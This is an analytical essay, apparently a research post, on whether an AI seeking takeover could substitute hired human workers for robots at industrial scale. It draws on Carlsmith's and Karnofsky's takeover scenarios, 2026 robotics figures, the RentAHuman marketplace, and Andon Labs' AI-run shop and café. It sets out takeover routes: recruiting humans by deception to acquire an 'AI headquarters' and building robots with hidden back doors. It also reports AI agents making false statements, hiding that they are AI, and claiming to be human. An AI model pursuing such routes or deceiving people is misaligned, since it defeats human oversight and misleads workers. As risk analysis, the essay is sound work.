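# Hired human labour as a substitute for robots at industrial scale in AI takeover scenarios

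## What is the physical gap, and what would it mean to fill it with hired people?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Arguments that this could happen usually begin with what such systems might do with information. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the more careful versions. It considers systems that plan, understand how power over people works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion. Most of that is desk work, but some of it, such as running experiments and building prototypes, is physical. A familiar objection is that software has no body, so even if it can design a machine, somebody else has to make it.

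Some of Carlsmith's own examples support the objection. He cites the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine to show how far human intelligence has reshaped the world, but all three took a great many workers and machines to build, as well as intelligence to plan. He also remarks in a footnote that a single uneducated human without help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. To affect the material world, intelligence needs what engineers call an actuator, which is anything that turns a decision into physical action, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a person following instructions. The physical gap is the difference between what an AI can do on computers and what it can bring about in the material world, and its size depends on which actuators the AI can command.

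Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and the physical gap matters most for the fifth, which holds that power-seeking by some AI systems will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. (He put the probability that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.) An AI could lie, copy itself and empty bank accounts without doing any physical work. But its servers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply, and people who notice the trouble can switch the servers off.

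### Paying someone to do it

The standard reply is that an AI could earn money online, or steal it, and pay people to do the physical work. A human proxy is a person who does physical work for an AI because they have been paid, persuaded or deceived. Payment is the most ordinary of these methods, since many people already take instructions from employers they have never met.

Holden Karnofsky gave an early full statement of the reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He credits parts of it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers", including the power to manipulate human psychology and to generate vast wealth quickly for itself or for human allies. An AI with both powers would be very good at recruiting people and could afford to pay them. But Bostrom's AI could also invent weapons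 that are quick and cheap to build, so it might not need to employ many people. Karnofsky wanted an argument that would hold for AI systems no cleverer than humans.

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. The danger comes from the number of copies. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computers used for training could then supply 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, compared with the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. The inputs are rough, and Karnofsky presents the case as a simplified example. Still, if the copies did research and traded in financial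 markets as well as skilled people do, they would not run short of money.

The AIs would run short of physical sites to operate from. The Cold Takes post therefore focuses on what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where AI systems can safely run servers and factories, do research, and construct robots and military equipment. To get one, the AIs recruit human allies by manipulation, deception, threats or honest promises, give them valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire land. Humans own the headquarters on paper, so the authorities might find it very hard to detect. An AI could make some deals without an ally by signing the contract digitally and wiring the payment itself. The AIs then use the headquarters to earn more money, buy more property and computing power, and build more factories.

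Karnofsky says that this is necessarily speculative, and asks the reader to imagine, as a comparison, a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilization and have only the internet to do it with. He thinks we should worry about them. That seems right, but the only human work he describes in any detail is owning, renting and signing, which a handful of people can do for a very large operation. He mentions factories only briefly, and doesn't say who would pour the concrete, who would keep the presses running in the second year, or how long it would all take. His main scenario doesn't depend on those answers, because he expects that humans will by then have put large numbers of robots and weapons under AI control anyway. If robots stay scarce, hired people would also have to do the work that his scenario gives to robots.

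### A parcel, a machine shop, a chip plant

Whether hired people could do the physical work an AI needs depends on the scale of that work. The three scales to distinguish are a single task, a firm or laboratory, and an industrial base that can expand itself.

Collecting a parcel is a single task. The instructions fit in a short message, and the worker already knows how to follow them. A photograph shows whether the job went well. If it went badly, the AI has lost one parcel and can ask somebody else.

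A machine shop is a firm that cuts metal parts to order. In one with twenty employees, someone has to order steel before it runs out, decide which late job goes first, recognise by sound that a cutting tool is wearing down, and find out why Tuesday's parts came out slightly too wide. Much of this takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. A thousand parcels collected by hired people would be good evidence that an AI can find, instruct and pay strangers. They would be very little evidence that it can keep twenty people working together for a year, because no parcel depends on the one before it, while nearly everything in the shop depends on what somebody else did that morning.

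A chip plant needs an industrial base to supply it. The plant takes in silicon wafers, very pure chemicals and gases, steady electricity, and replacement parts for highly specialised machines. Each of its suppliers has suppliers of its own, back to the mines and power stations. The machine shop might well be one of them, but even an excellent shop would prove little about the rest, because it buys its lathes, steel and power from an economy it does not have to run. Industrial scale means enough physical work to run and enlarge that entire chain. One missing gas can halt the plant, however well the other suppliers perform. Enlarging the chain is harder than running it, because the chain must then produce new lathes and power stations on top of its ordinary products.

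An AI would not have to work through these scales in order. It might buy a working firm that already has a manager, without first hiring someone to fetch a parcel. It could also buy from the world's existing industries for as long as people kept selling to it. So the scale that matters depends on the route to takeover. Cold Takes mentions biological weapons and "overwhelming amounts of military equipment" as means of defeating humanity. A laboratory might be enough to make the biological weapons, but the equipment would require factories and the industries that supply them. An AI that wanted to outlast its human suppliers would need still more, because it would have to become a self-sufficient AI, one with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without human workers.

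### Doing the work and saving the time

Human workers already keep the world's mines, power plants and chip plants running, so in one sense people can do the work at every scale. It is uncertain whether they could do it with an AI planning the work, instructing them and checking the result, and whether they would work for such an employer, knowingly or not.

Even if hired people could and would do the physical work an AI needs, it does not follow that hiring them removes the delay that weak robotics would cause. The two claims are easy to confuse because "an AI could just pay people" sounds like an answer to both. Karnofsky's reply shows at most that an AI could use money to gain physical power, not how long that would take.

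Suppose, for illustration, that robots good enough and numerous enough to run an industrial base are fifteen years away. If an AI could recruit, train and organise people to run one in three years, hiring would save it twelve years. If recruiting, training and construction took fourteen years, people could still do the work, but hiring would save only one year. If the AI's plan succeeds only once it can do without people altogether, a human workforce helps only to the extent that it makes the robots arrive sooner. Cold Takes briefly raises this possibility, suggesting that AIs might work with humans, some of them unaware of the purpose, to manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden back doors.

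A job that hired people could not do well under an AI's direction would not necessarily cause much delay either, because existing machines might already do it.

### Robots in late 2026

The world has plenty of one sort of robot, the industrial robot. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the stock of industrial robots reached 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. At 9% a year, the robot doubling time, which is the time it takes the number of working robots to double, is about eight years. The federation forecasts that annual installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which is steady rather than explosive growth.

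Most industrial robots are fixed, single-purpose machines that assemble, inspect, pick or sort, as the China research institute MERICS points out. Workers also far outnumber them. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the global average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, or one robot for every 66 people. Even Singapore, which ranks second in the world with 873, has more than eleven people per robot. To run today's factories, an AI would need their staff as well as their machines.

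The closest mechanical substitute for those staff is the humanoid, a roughly human-shaped robot that works in spaces designed for people. Counts for 2025 vary widely. The research firm Omdia put shipments at more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). The robotics federation counted about 7,000 because it left out consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

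Production has since risen steeply. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. Its later tally, reported in IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), adds over 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total past 38,000. Other counts for the first half differ by a few thousand. TechNode (2026) reported 19,100 worldwide. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC that put China's shipments alone above 19,000, which implies a world total above 24,000. The firms seem to disagree on what counts as a humanoid, but by any of these counts, shipments in 2026 will far exceed those in 2025.

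The counts cover deliveries, so it is harder to establish how many of these machines do useful factory work. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturing took 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 2,900 robots, and that warehousing and logistics took 5%, or about 1,100. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. TechNode puts the share for "industrial and commercial applications" at over 70%, but that category is much broader than manufacturing and may well include robots that greet customers.

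Robots delivered to a factory don't necessarily do useful work, either. Susanne Bieller, the robotics federation's secretary general, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did nothing productive. Research institutions, or companies that wanted data for improving AI models, had bought them. She said in the same Straits Times report that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants. When Counterpoint published its third-quarter figures, its analysts still described manufacturing and warehouse use as proof of concept. Most of the growth came from robots that serve the public. IT Home reports that the Chinese maker AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, many times the number in any of those car plants.

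AgiBot gives a more hopeful account in the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), claiming that its robots now perform real production functions and sort good products from faulty ones without error. It says its first workstation took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks. Although AgiBot is describing its own product and sorting is a narrow job, the fall in set-up time matters because it affects how fast robots could spread once they work. However, MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, another leading Chinese maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

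These figures suggest that factories had received at least a few thousand humanoids by late 2026, and that rather fewer were doing work the factory would otherwise have paid a person to do. Bank of America's analysts expect 1.2 million shipments by 2030, while TechNode cites a projection of 500,000. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics said that mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers would not happen in the near or medium term.

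## What have AI systems managed to get done by hiring people?

During 2026, people took paid work from AI agents in two settings that outsiders could observe, an online marketplace for errands and a pair of small businesses. (An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by sending email or spending money.) At the businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, an agent recruited the staff and told them what to do. Neither setting comes near industrial scale, but they give some idea of how far AI systems have got with single tasks and very small firms.

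### Errands on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a site where people list their skills, location and rates, opened in February 2026. An AI agent can search the list, post a job, choose a worker and release the payment on its own. Humans can post jobs as well. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, the first offers included $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it, $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing, and an errand to pick up a registered package from a post office. The article described the site as probably a gimmick.

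The best measurement of what happened after the launch comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), by two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar. They downloaded all 303 postings that were publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch. A single posting can offer places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 together offered 12,049. The homepage showed the same number that day as its total of "bounties", the site's word for jobs, so press reports of eleven or twelve thousand jobs were probably counting places rather than postings. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the postings offered under $10.

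At least 97% of the 12,049 places went unfilled, but the exact share is hard to determine. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 postings, or 97.4%, were filled or partly filled. That is almost certainly a slip, because they also list 168 postings as still open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 seems to be a count of workers, since they attribute 194 of it to nine postings, mostly social media campaigns recruiting many people to do the same thing, and another 42 to jobs for a single worker. Dividing 295 by the 12,049 places gives a fill rate of about 2.4%. A separate breakdown in the same paper gives 0.8%, which is inconsistent with that figure.

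Requesters had marked 37 postings as completed, but 35 of those show no filled place. The site lets a requester close a job by hand, so "completed" may mean that someone did the work or only that the requester lost interest. One of the researchers tried a job. He followed an Instagram page as the posting asked and sent a screenshot with his application, but nobody accepted the application or paid him. He and his co-author suspect that requesters systematically get the work done at the application stage and then disappear. One unpaid job is weak evidence for that, since abandoned postings on a two-week-old website would look much the same.

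A WIRED reporter had no better luck on RentAHuman. He applied for several tasks and earned nothing, according to Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an investment newsletter that retells his story. Many of the jobs were marketing stunts, such as delivering flowers with a startup's logo attached. He also found that he needed a cryptocurrency wallet to get paid, because the site's ordinary payment option didn't work.

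The places stayed empty even though many people applied. The median posting drew 29 applications, and Mehta and Deshkumar's figures for the separate posting channels add up to 29,953, though the paper elsewhere gives a total of 50,953. One posting alone attracted 7,815 people, but most of the others also had plenty of candidates. Applicants had little idea whether they would be working for a machine, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human" whether or not software had done the posting. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported from the site's own counters that, in the first days, more than 160,000 people had signed up for work and 81 AI agents were offering it.

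So an AI that wanted an errand done in February 2026 would quickly have found people willing to do it. The marketplace lacked requesters who followed through by picking someone, checking the result and paying. Those are also the parts of an employer's job that become harder in a firm.

It isn't clear how many of the requesters were AI systems. Ninety-nine of the 303 postings (32.7%) came through programming interfaces instead of the website, from 28 accounts. The busiest account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, so software was surely doing the posting. But a person may have written the script and decided what it should ask for, and Mehta and Deshkumar note that a programmatic posting need not come from an autonomous AI. The figure could also understate automation, because a program can operate an ordinary web browser. The postings don't show which models were involved, because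 posters choose their own display names, and an account that called itself "Claude" also used two other names.

One of the automated systems shows how rough these early attempts were. It asked workers to phone organisations, confirm details such as opening hours, and submit the answers to a web address where software would collect them. Some of its postings gave a "localhost" address, which always refers to the computer using it, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the answers to their own machine. Mehta and Deshkumar take the address as a sign that a program wrote the postings, which seems right.

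Very few jobs on RentAHuman, a site that promises to give AI a body, required a physical presence. Workers could do 91.7% of the jobs from anywhere, and only 14 postings required someone to be at a particular place. Since 14 is 8.3% of the 168 open postings, the percentages probably describe those and not all 303. One on-site posting, from an agent called Clawdia, was for a person to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar counted postings, not completed jobs, so their study can't confirm that anyone brought the drink. Most of the other postings were for online chores, and several dozen were for help with fraud, deception or similar misuse.

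Little information is available from after February. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, later claimed more than 787,000 profiles, up from 539,000 in February, but gave no number for jobs completed or paid. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) still described the jobs as usually brief. The February figures date from when the site was two weeks old and full of people trying it out, so its fill rate may have improved a great deal since.

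### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, is a test at the scale of a small firm. It belongs to Andon Labs, a ten-person startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see how they behave. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, the startup describes its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to open a shop and make a profit. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. The shop opened on 1 April 2026.

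Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It watches the shop through security cameras and uses email, a telephone and a payment card. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, adds that Luna found painters and other contractors on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna thus got people to turn an empty commercial space into a working shop, which goes well beyond anything documented on RentAHuman.

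Luna also recruited the staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed candidates by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes, not always mentioning that it was an AI. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* reports three hires, one of them part-time. The workers greet customers, restock the shelves and do other physical tasks. Luna sends them instructions over the messaging service Slack and sometimes asks for photographs of the shop floor.

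Luna's mistakes are well known. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with an alphabetical location menu. Its scheduling errors matter more, because coordinating people is a large part of a manager's job. At first it scheduled too few workers for the busy weekend hours, and it changed this only after discussing it with the Andon Labs team. The day after the opening, it lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. Emailing everyone is workable in a shop with three employees, but it would work much less well in a plant with three hundred, where the missing person may be the only one who can run a particular machine.

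### How much of it was Luna?

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told USA TODAY that apart from the lease Luna has "full autonomy". But according to Moneywise's account of the same reporting, the company's team approves significant purchases. The company also obtained the permits and legally employs everyone in the shop. It guarantees their pay, handles personnel matters and sorts out wages when Luna cancels a shift. Andon Labs reasonably argues that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgment alone. But because the applicants accepted jobs with a company that had human founders and a payroll, their willingness to sign up is weak evidence that people would join a firm with no humans behind the AI agent.

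*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and refers the harder ones to "the Board". This is plausible for routine matters such as ordering greeting cards, but Luna is not a reliable source. The OECD incident record *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), which lists an NBC News report of 11 April, classifies the shop as an AI incident partly because Luna had made false statements.

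Humans were heavily involved in the best-documented decision, the dismissal of an employee in August 2026, although headlines credited the AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the agent had decided to fire the worker, and complained that the shop had no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs. According to the conversation logs described by The Next Web, the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and although it issued warnings and arranged extra training, it took no contractual step. Eventually people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna then proposed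 a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

The Next Web also claims that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt. That seems too strong, because Luna chose the staff and the stock after one very general instruction. The episode does show that Luna failed to enforce a simple rule over several months, even though the rule was its own and it had access to the cameras, messages and shift records.

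The forgotten policy looks at least partly like a failure of the harness, which is the term *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) uses for the software that surrounds a model and supplies its memory, tools and reminders. It should not be read as a limit of AI in general. A program that compared arrival times with the rota every Monday would have caught the problem in the first weeks, and programmers could write one without any improvement in the model. The paper also warns that a demonstration can establish that something is feasible without showing much about how reliably it works. Andon Market is a single shop, so its successes should be read as cautiously as its failures.

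### Running the shop, or holding the checklist

The employees' accounts suggest that the shop would get by with even less management. The one who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had and his boss "a damn near non-entity". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview in which another clerk, Felix, said it was almost as if he were running the store, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna keeps track of deliveries and deals with suppliers, while the clerks do the physical work and use their own judgment about instructions. Felix sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back room because that would leave the sales floor empty. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover in the floor, mistaking it for a loose coaster. He still considers Luna a decent manager, particularly because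 it is flexible about time off.

An AI that wants physical work done may not need to be a good manager if it can hire people who know their jobs and correct its mistakes. Human owners who know little about their own trade do this all the time. A sceptic would say that the clerk is the one running the shop, despite the publicity about the AI. I expect this kind of hiring to work best where the work is familiar and each employee can finish a task alone, as in a shop, and less well where a plausible but wrong instruction does damage before anybody notices.

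Luna caused more trouble by being offline than by making mistakes. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. The Next Web recounts that two visitors tried to buy a pair of mugs in June while Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee at the counter to take cash or a card. The purchase took about two weeks of emails and broken payment links, and the mugs arrived in pieces. Payment had become a bottleneck task, meaning one that limits total output because everything else must wait for it. The cause was the shop's rules rather than the employee's skill, and Andon Labs could remove the bottleneck by letting the clerks use a till.

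The shop has not made a profit. It had lost about $13,000 by late April, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, according to bzh.life. In September an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, because five months' rent at $7,500 a month would come to $37,500, leaving almost nothing for wages, stock and model fees. Unless sales were much better than visitors describe, Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills with other money.

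Profit may be the wrong test for a takeover scenario. New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs says it never expected this one to make a profit. Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" would need premises and people more than customers, and an AI with plenty of money could afford many losses of this size. The shop's finances are evidence against the idea that an agent like Luna could start with little and grow rich by employing people, but they matter much less if the money comes from somewhere else.

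### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Human baristas make and serve the coffee. Fortune reports that the lead agent hired a barista by itself: it advertised the job, screened the applications, held the phone interviews and made the offers. Luna's hiring is less likely to have been a fluke, since a model from a different company could also recruit staff. But Andon Labs set up both businesses, so the two trials are not independent.

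One barista told AFP that he got the job after a 30-minute interview and that the pay was good, but he was less happy with other parts of the job. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to buy supplies with his own money. Andon Labs said that it would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor wages, but nobody seems to have stepped in over the messages. He was still working there, which suggests that decent pay can get people to tolerate a bad employer to some extent, though the evidence covers only a few weeks in a famous café.

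Besides providing labour, Mona's staff caught mistakes in its orders. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". They caught these errors easily because doing so took only everyday knowledge of food. Fewer people would catch a comparable mistake with an industrial solvent, so the AI would have to hire someone with the relevant knowledge.

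The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks and had 50 to 80 customers a day, but by May it had less than $5,000 of its starting budget left. Many customers came out of curiosity about Mona, so the takings are weak evidence of how an ordinary café under the same management would do.

### What a better model might change

An earlier trial, Project Vend, gives some evidence on whether these agents improve, though it tested trading more than employing people. Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, the team switched to a newer model and added software for customer records, inventory and payments. Revenue rose and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared.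 Because the team changed the model and the tools together, it is unclear how much each helped.

Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and imposters. Wall Street Journal reporters had meanwhile persuaded another Andon Labs vending agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. An employer that believes whatever people tell it is vulnerable to false expense claims and time sheets, and more so as it hires more people. Ordinary firms limit such losses with receipts, audits and second signatures. An AI could use the same methods, but neither the shop nor the café has been large enough to need many of them.

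The founders of Andon Market expect newer models to do better. They told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that they would keep replacing Luna's model with the best one available, and that a profit within the three-year lease was feasible. Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which they considered unlikely.

In September 2026 Andon Labs also announced Pion, a version of its platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, banking and a phone. It is a research preview with a waiting list, and the company hopes users will run experiments in many more fields than it could cover itself. A workshop or a small laboratory would be a more useful test than another shop, because employees in those workplaces depend on one another's work.

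## Why might many small hired jobs not add up to a factory?

Suppose an AI tried to run the twenty-person machine shop without employing anybody. It owns the building and the lathes, and every morning it posts the day's work online as separate jobs, such as sawing a bar to length, setting up a lathe, drilling holes or measuring parts. This is piecework, in which the buyer pays for each finished job and owes the worker nothing afterwards. People who think that human proxies suit only small, discrete tasks would expect the shop to fail, no matter how many people applied or how much money the AI had. The best reasons for agreeing with them come from economists who were trying to explain why firms exist.

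### The cost of buying each job separately

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, tried to explain why so many people work under a manager if prices can direct production. He pointed out that a workman who moves to another department usually does so because he was ordered to, not because the pay was better there. Coase's explanation is that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a contract for every exchange. An employer replaces those contracts with one, under which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

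The contract leaves the directions open because the employer often can't say in advance what will need doing. Nobody in the machine shop knew on Monday that Tuesday's parts would come out too wide. Coase thought this mattered much more for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually state the main features in advance. The AI could order ten thousand bolts by specification and get what it wanted. It would have more trouble specifying the job of finding out what is wrong with a lathe, and still more trouble agreeing a price for that job with somebody who has never seen the lathe.

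In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) built this idea into a testable theory. Nobody can foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. The gaps do little harm when the work is generic, because either side can find another partner. They do more harm when an unexpected event forces a change of plan after one side has invested in something that is worth much less elsewhere, which Williamson calls asset specificity. That investment may be knowledge. A machinist who has spent six months learning the quirks of one lathe is worth more to that shop than to any other, and even if fifty people first bid for the job, only one now has that knowledge. Williamson predicts that buyers will tend to bring such work inside a firm, where a common boss can change the plan and settle disputes. He reports that researchers had run more than 800 tests of the theory by 2006,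 with broadly favourable results.

Both economists accepted that markets can organise some physical production. Coase mentions the Lancashire cotton industry, where a weaver could rent power and a place in a shop, and get looms and yarn on credit. Williamson notes that designers can make a product less dependent on specific assets if they accept some loss of performance. An AI might therefore redesign its parts so that each step needed only common tools and skills. It could do a good deal of manufacturing that way, though probably not the most demanding kind.

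### A hundred steps, each of which has to work

Coase and Williamson explain why piecework is expensive. A model by the economist Michael Kremer helps to show why it might also produce very little that works. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named the model after the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind of them malfunctioned. He defines a worker's quality, q, as the share of the product's maximum value that can be expected to survive that worker's task. Expected output is then

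E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where k is capital, α governs how much extra capital adds to output, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everyone performs perfectly. The important part is the bracket, because the qualities multiply. If workers in two of the tasks become half as good, output falls by 75%, even though everybody else works as well as before.

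In the simplest case, a worker either does a step properly, with probability q, or ruins the product. If all the workers are equally good and their mistakes are independent, a product that needs n steps comes out sound with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500. With q = 0.999, it is 90% and 61%. Someone hiring for a single errand would barely notice the difference between these two levels of reliability, but over 500 steps the better workers make about ninety times as many sound products.

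Kremer assumes that hiring more workers can't make up for a lack of skill within a production chain. For example, two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. An AI could pay ten people to do the same step and keep the best result, but only if it could tell which result was best.

Splitting work into smaller jobs does not by itself make things worse. Kremer says there is no reason to expect more mistakes if one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut. In his example, a waiter can be treated as performing one task with a q of 0.97 or three tasks with a q of about 0.99 each, which multiply to about the same figure. The damage comes from mistakes in handing work from one person to the next. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) tries to measure this for groups of AI agents by adding up, for each event in a piece of work, the burden of the handoff itself, the information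 lost in summarising, any drift in meaning, the effort of checking and governance, and computing time. Hired strangers would face most of these problems and burdens too. For example, the person who measures a part may not know that the bar was slightly bent unless somebody thought to ask the person who drilled the holes.

Kremer's arithmetic doesn't depend on who employs the workers. He says that all the stages could take place in one firm, or each in a separate firm. But an employer learns each worker's q, partly from interviews and mostly from watching the work. An AI that hired a different stranger for every step would have to guess it. Ratings would help, and so would rehiring good workers, though repeatedly hiring the same twenty people would come close to employing them.

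### Inspection and repair

Real factories can make products that take far more than 500 steps, even though their workers make mistakes, because they inspect the work and fix faults. If inspectors catch and correct 90% of errors, q, the chance that a step ends up correct, rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The success rate over 500 steps then rises from 0.7% to 61%. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would raise it to 95%.

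These figures assume that workers can repair faults. For the 500-step product, with q at 0.99 and an inspector who spots every error immediately, each sound product takes about 505 steps of work if the worker can redo a faulty step. If every error ruins the piece and the shop has to start again, it takes about 15,000. That rises to about 76,000 if nobody inspects the piece until the end. So piecework looks much more promising for assembling furniture, where people can undo a bad joint, than for making computer chips, where they usually can't undo a bad layer.

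An AI could limit the waste from mistakes by hiring cheaply for the early steps and spending more on good workers for the last ones, when a mistake destroys the most value. Kremer describes a similar division of work in Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the result was acceptable.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss a model by the economist Zhong in which each member of a chain may correct an existing error or add a new one. The members with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should come last. Suppose a checker fixes 90% of faulty steps but spoils 1% of good ones. If 99% of steps are correct before the check (q = 0.99), about 98.9% are correct after it, which is slightly worse than having no checker.

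Catching the last few errors also takes a lot of effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a common formula for the chance of detecting an error, 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort spent on checking and α is the checker's skill. Under this formula, raising detection from 90% to 99% means doubling the effort. The formula describes people checking an AI's output, so it may not fit machined parts exactly, but diminishing returns seem likely there too.

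### Checking work through a camera

The AI in the machine shop can't pick up a part to inspect it, so it relies on cameras, whatever instruments it has bought, and the workers' reports.

Cameras can check a fair amount of the work. Axios' *Automating humans with AI* described in 2019 how a few American factories had put cameras above workers assembling car parts and electronics. Software from a startup called Drishti timed each step and looked for mistakes, so that supervisors could find where something had gone wrong. The company's chief executive was describing his own product, but video can plausibly show missing parts, skipped steps and misplaced parts. It can't show how tight a bolt is, whether a weld is hollow inside, or whether a surface was clean before somebody painted it. Software can also misread what video does show, as when the AI manager of the San Francisco shop mistook an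 electrical cover for a coaster.

Instruments fill some of these gaps. A wrench can record how hard the worker turned it, an X-ray can reveal a hollow weld, and a digital gauge can send its reading straight to the AI. But somebody has to put the gauge on the right part, and a worker paid for each good part has a reason to measure the same good one twice. Zhu and Cai define verifiable success as success that people can check with evidence from outside the model's own account. For hired work, the evidence should also come from outside the worker's account.

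An AI could check hired work in the ways that human buyers do. It could pay a second stranger to measure the parts again, slip a few bad ones into the batch to see whether the inspector rejects them, or test a sample until it breaks. These methods work reasonably well for parts that a customer can measure on arrival, but each check adds another job to buy and another person whose honesty is uncertain.

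Slow damage is harder to catch. Williamson notes that when one firm takes over its supplier, failures to maintain equipment are discovered late and are hard to prove. If a hired stranger skips greasing a bearing, the photograph looks the same. By the time the bearing seizes months later, thirty other strangers may have used the machine. A vibration sensor might give some warning. A permanent machinist has more reason to grease the bearing because she will still be using the machine when it fails.

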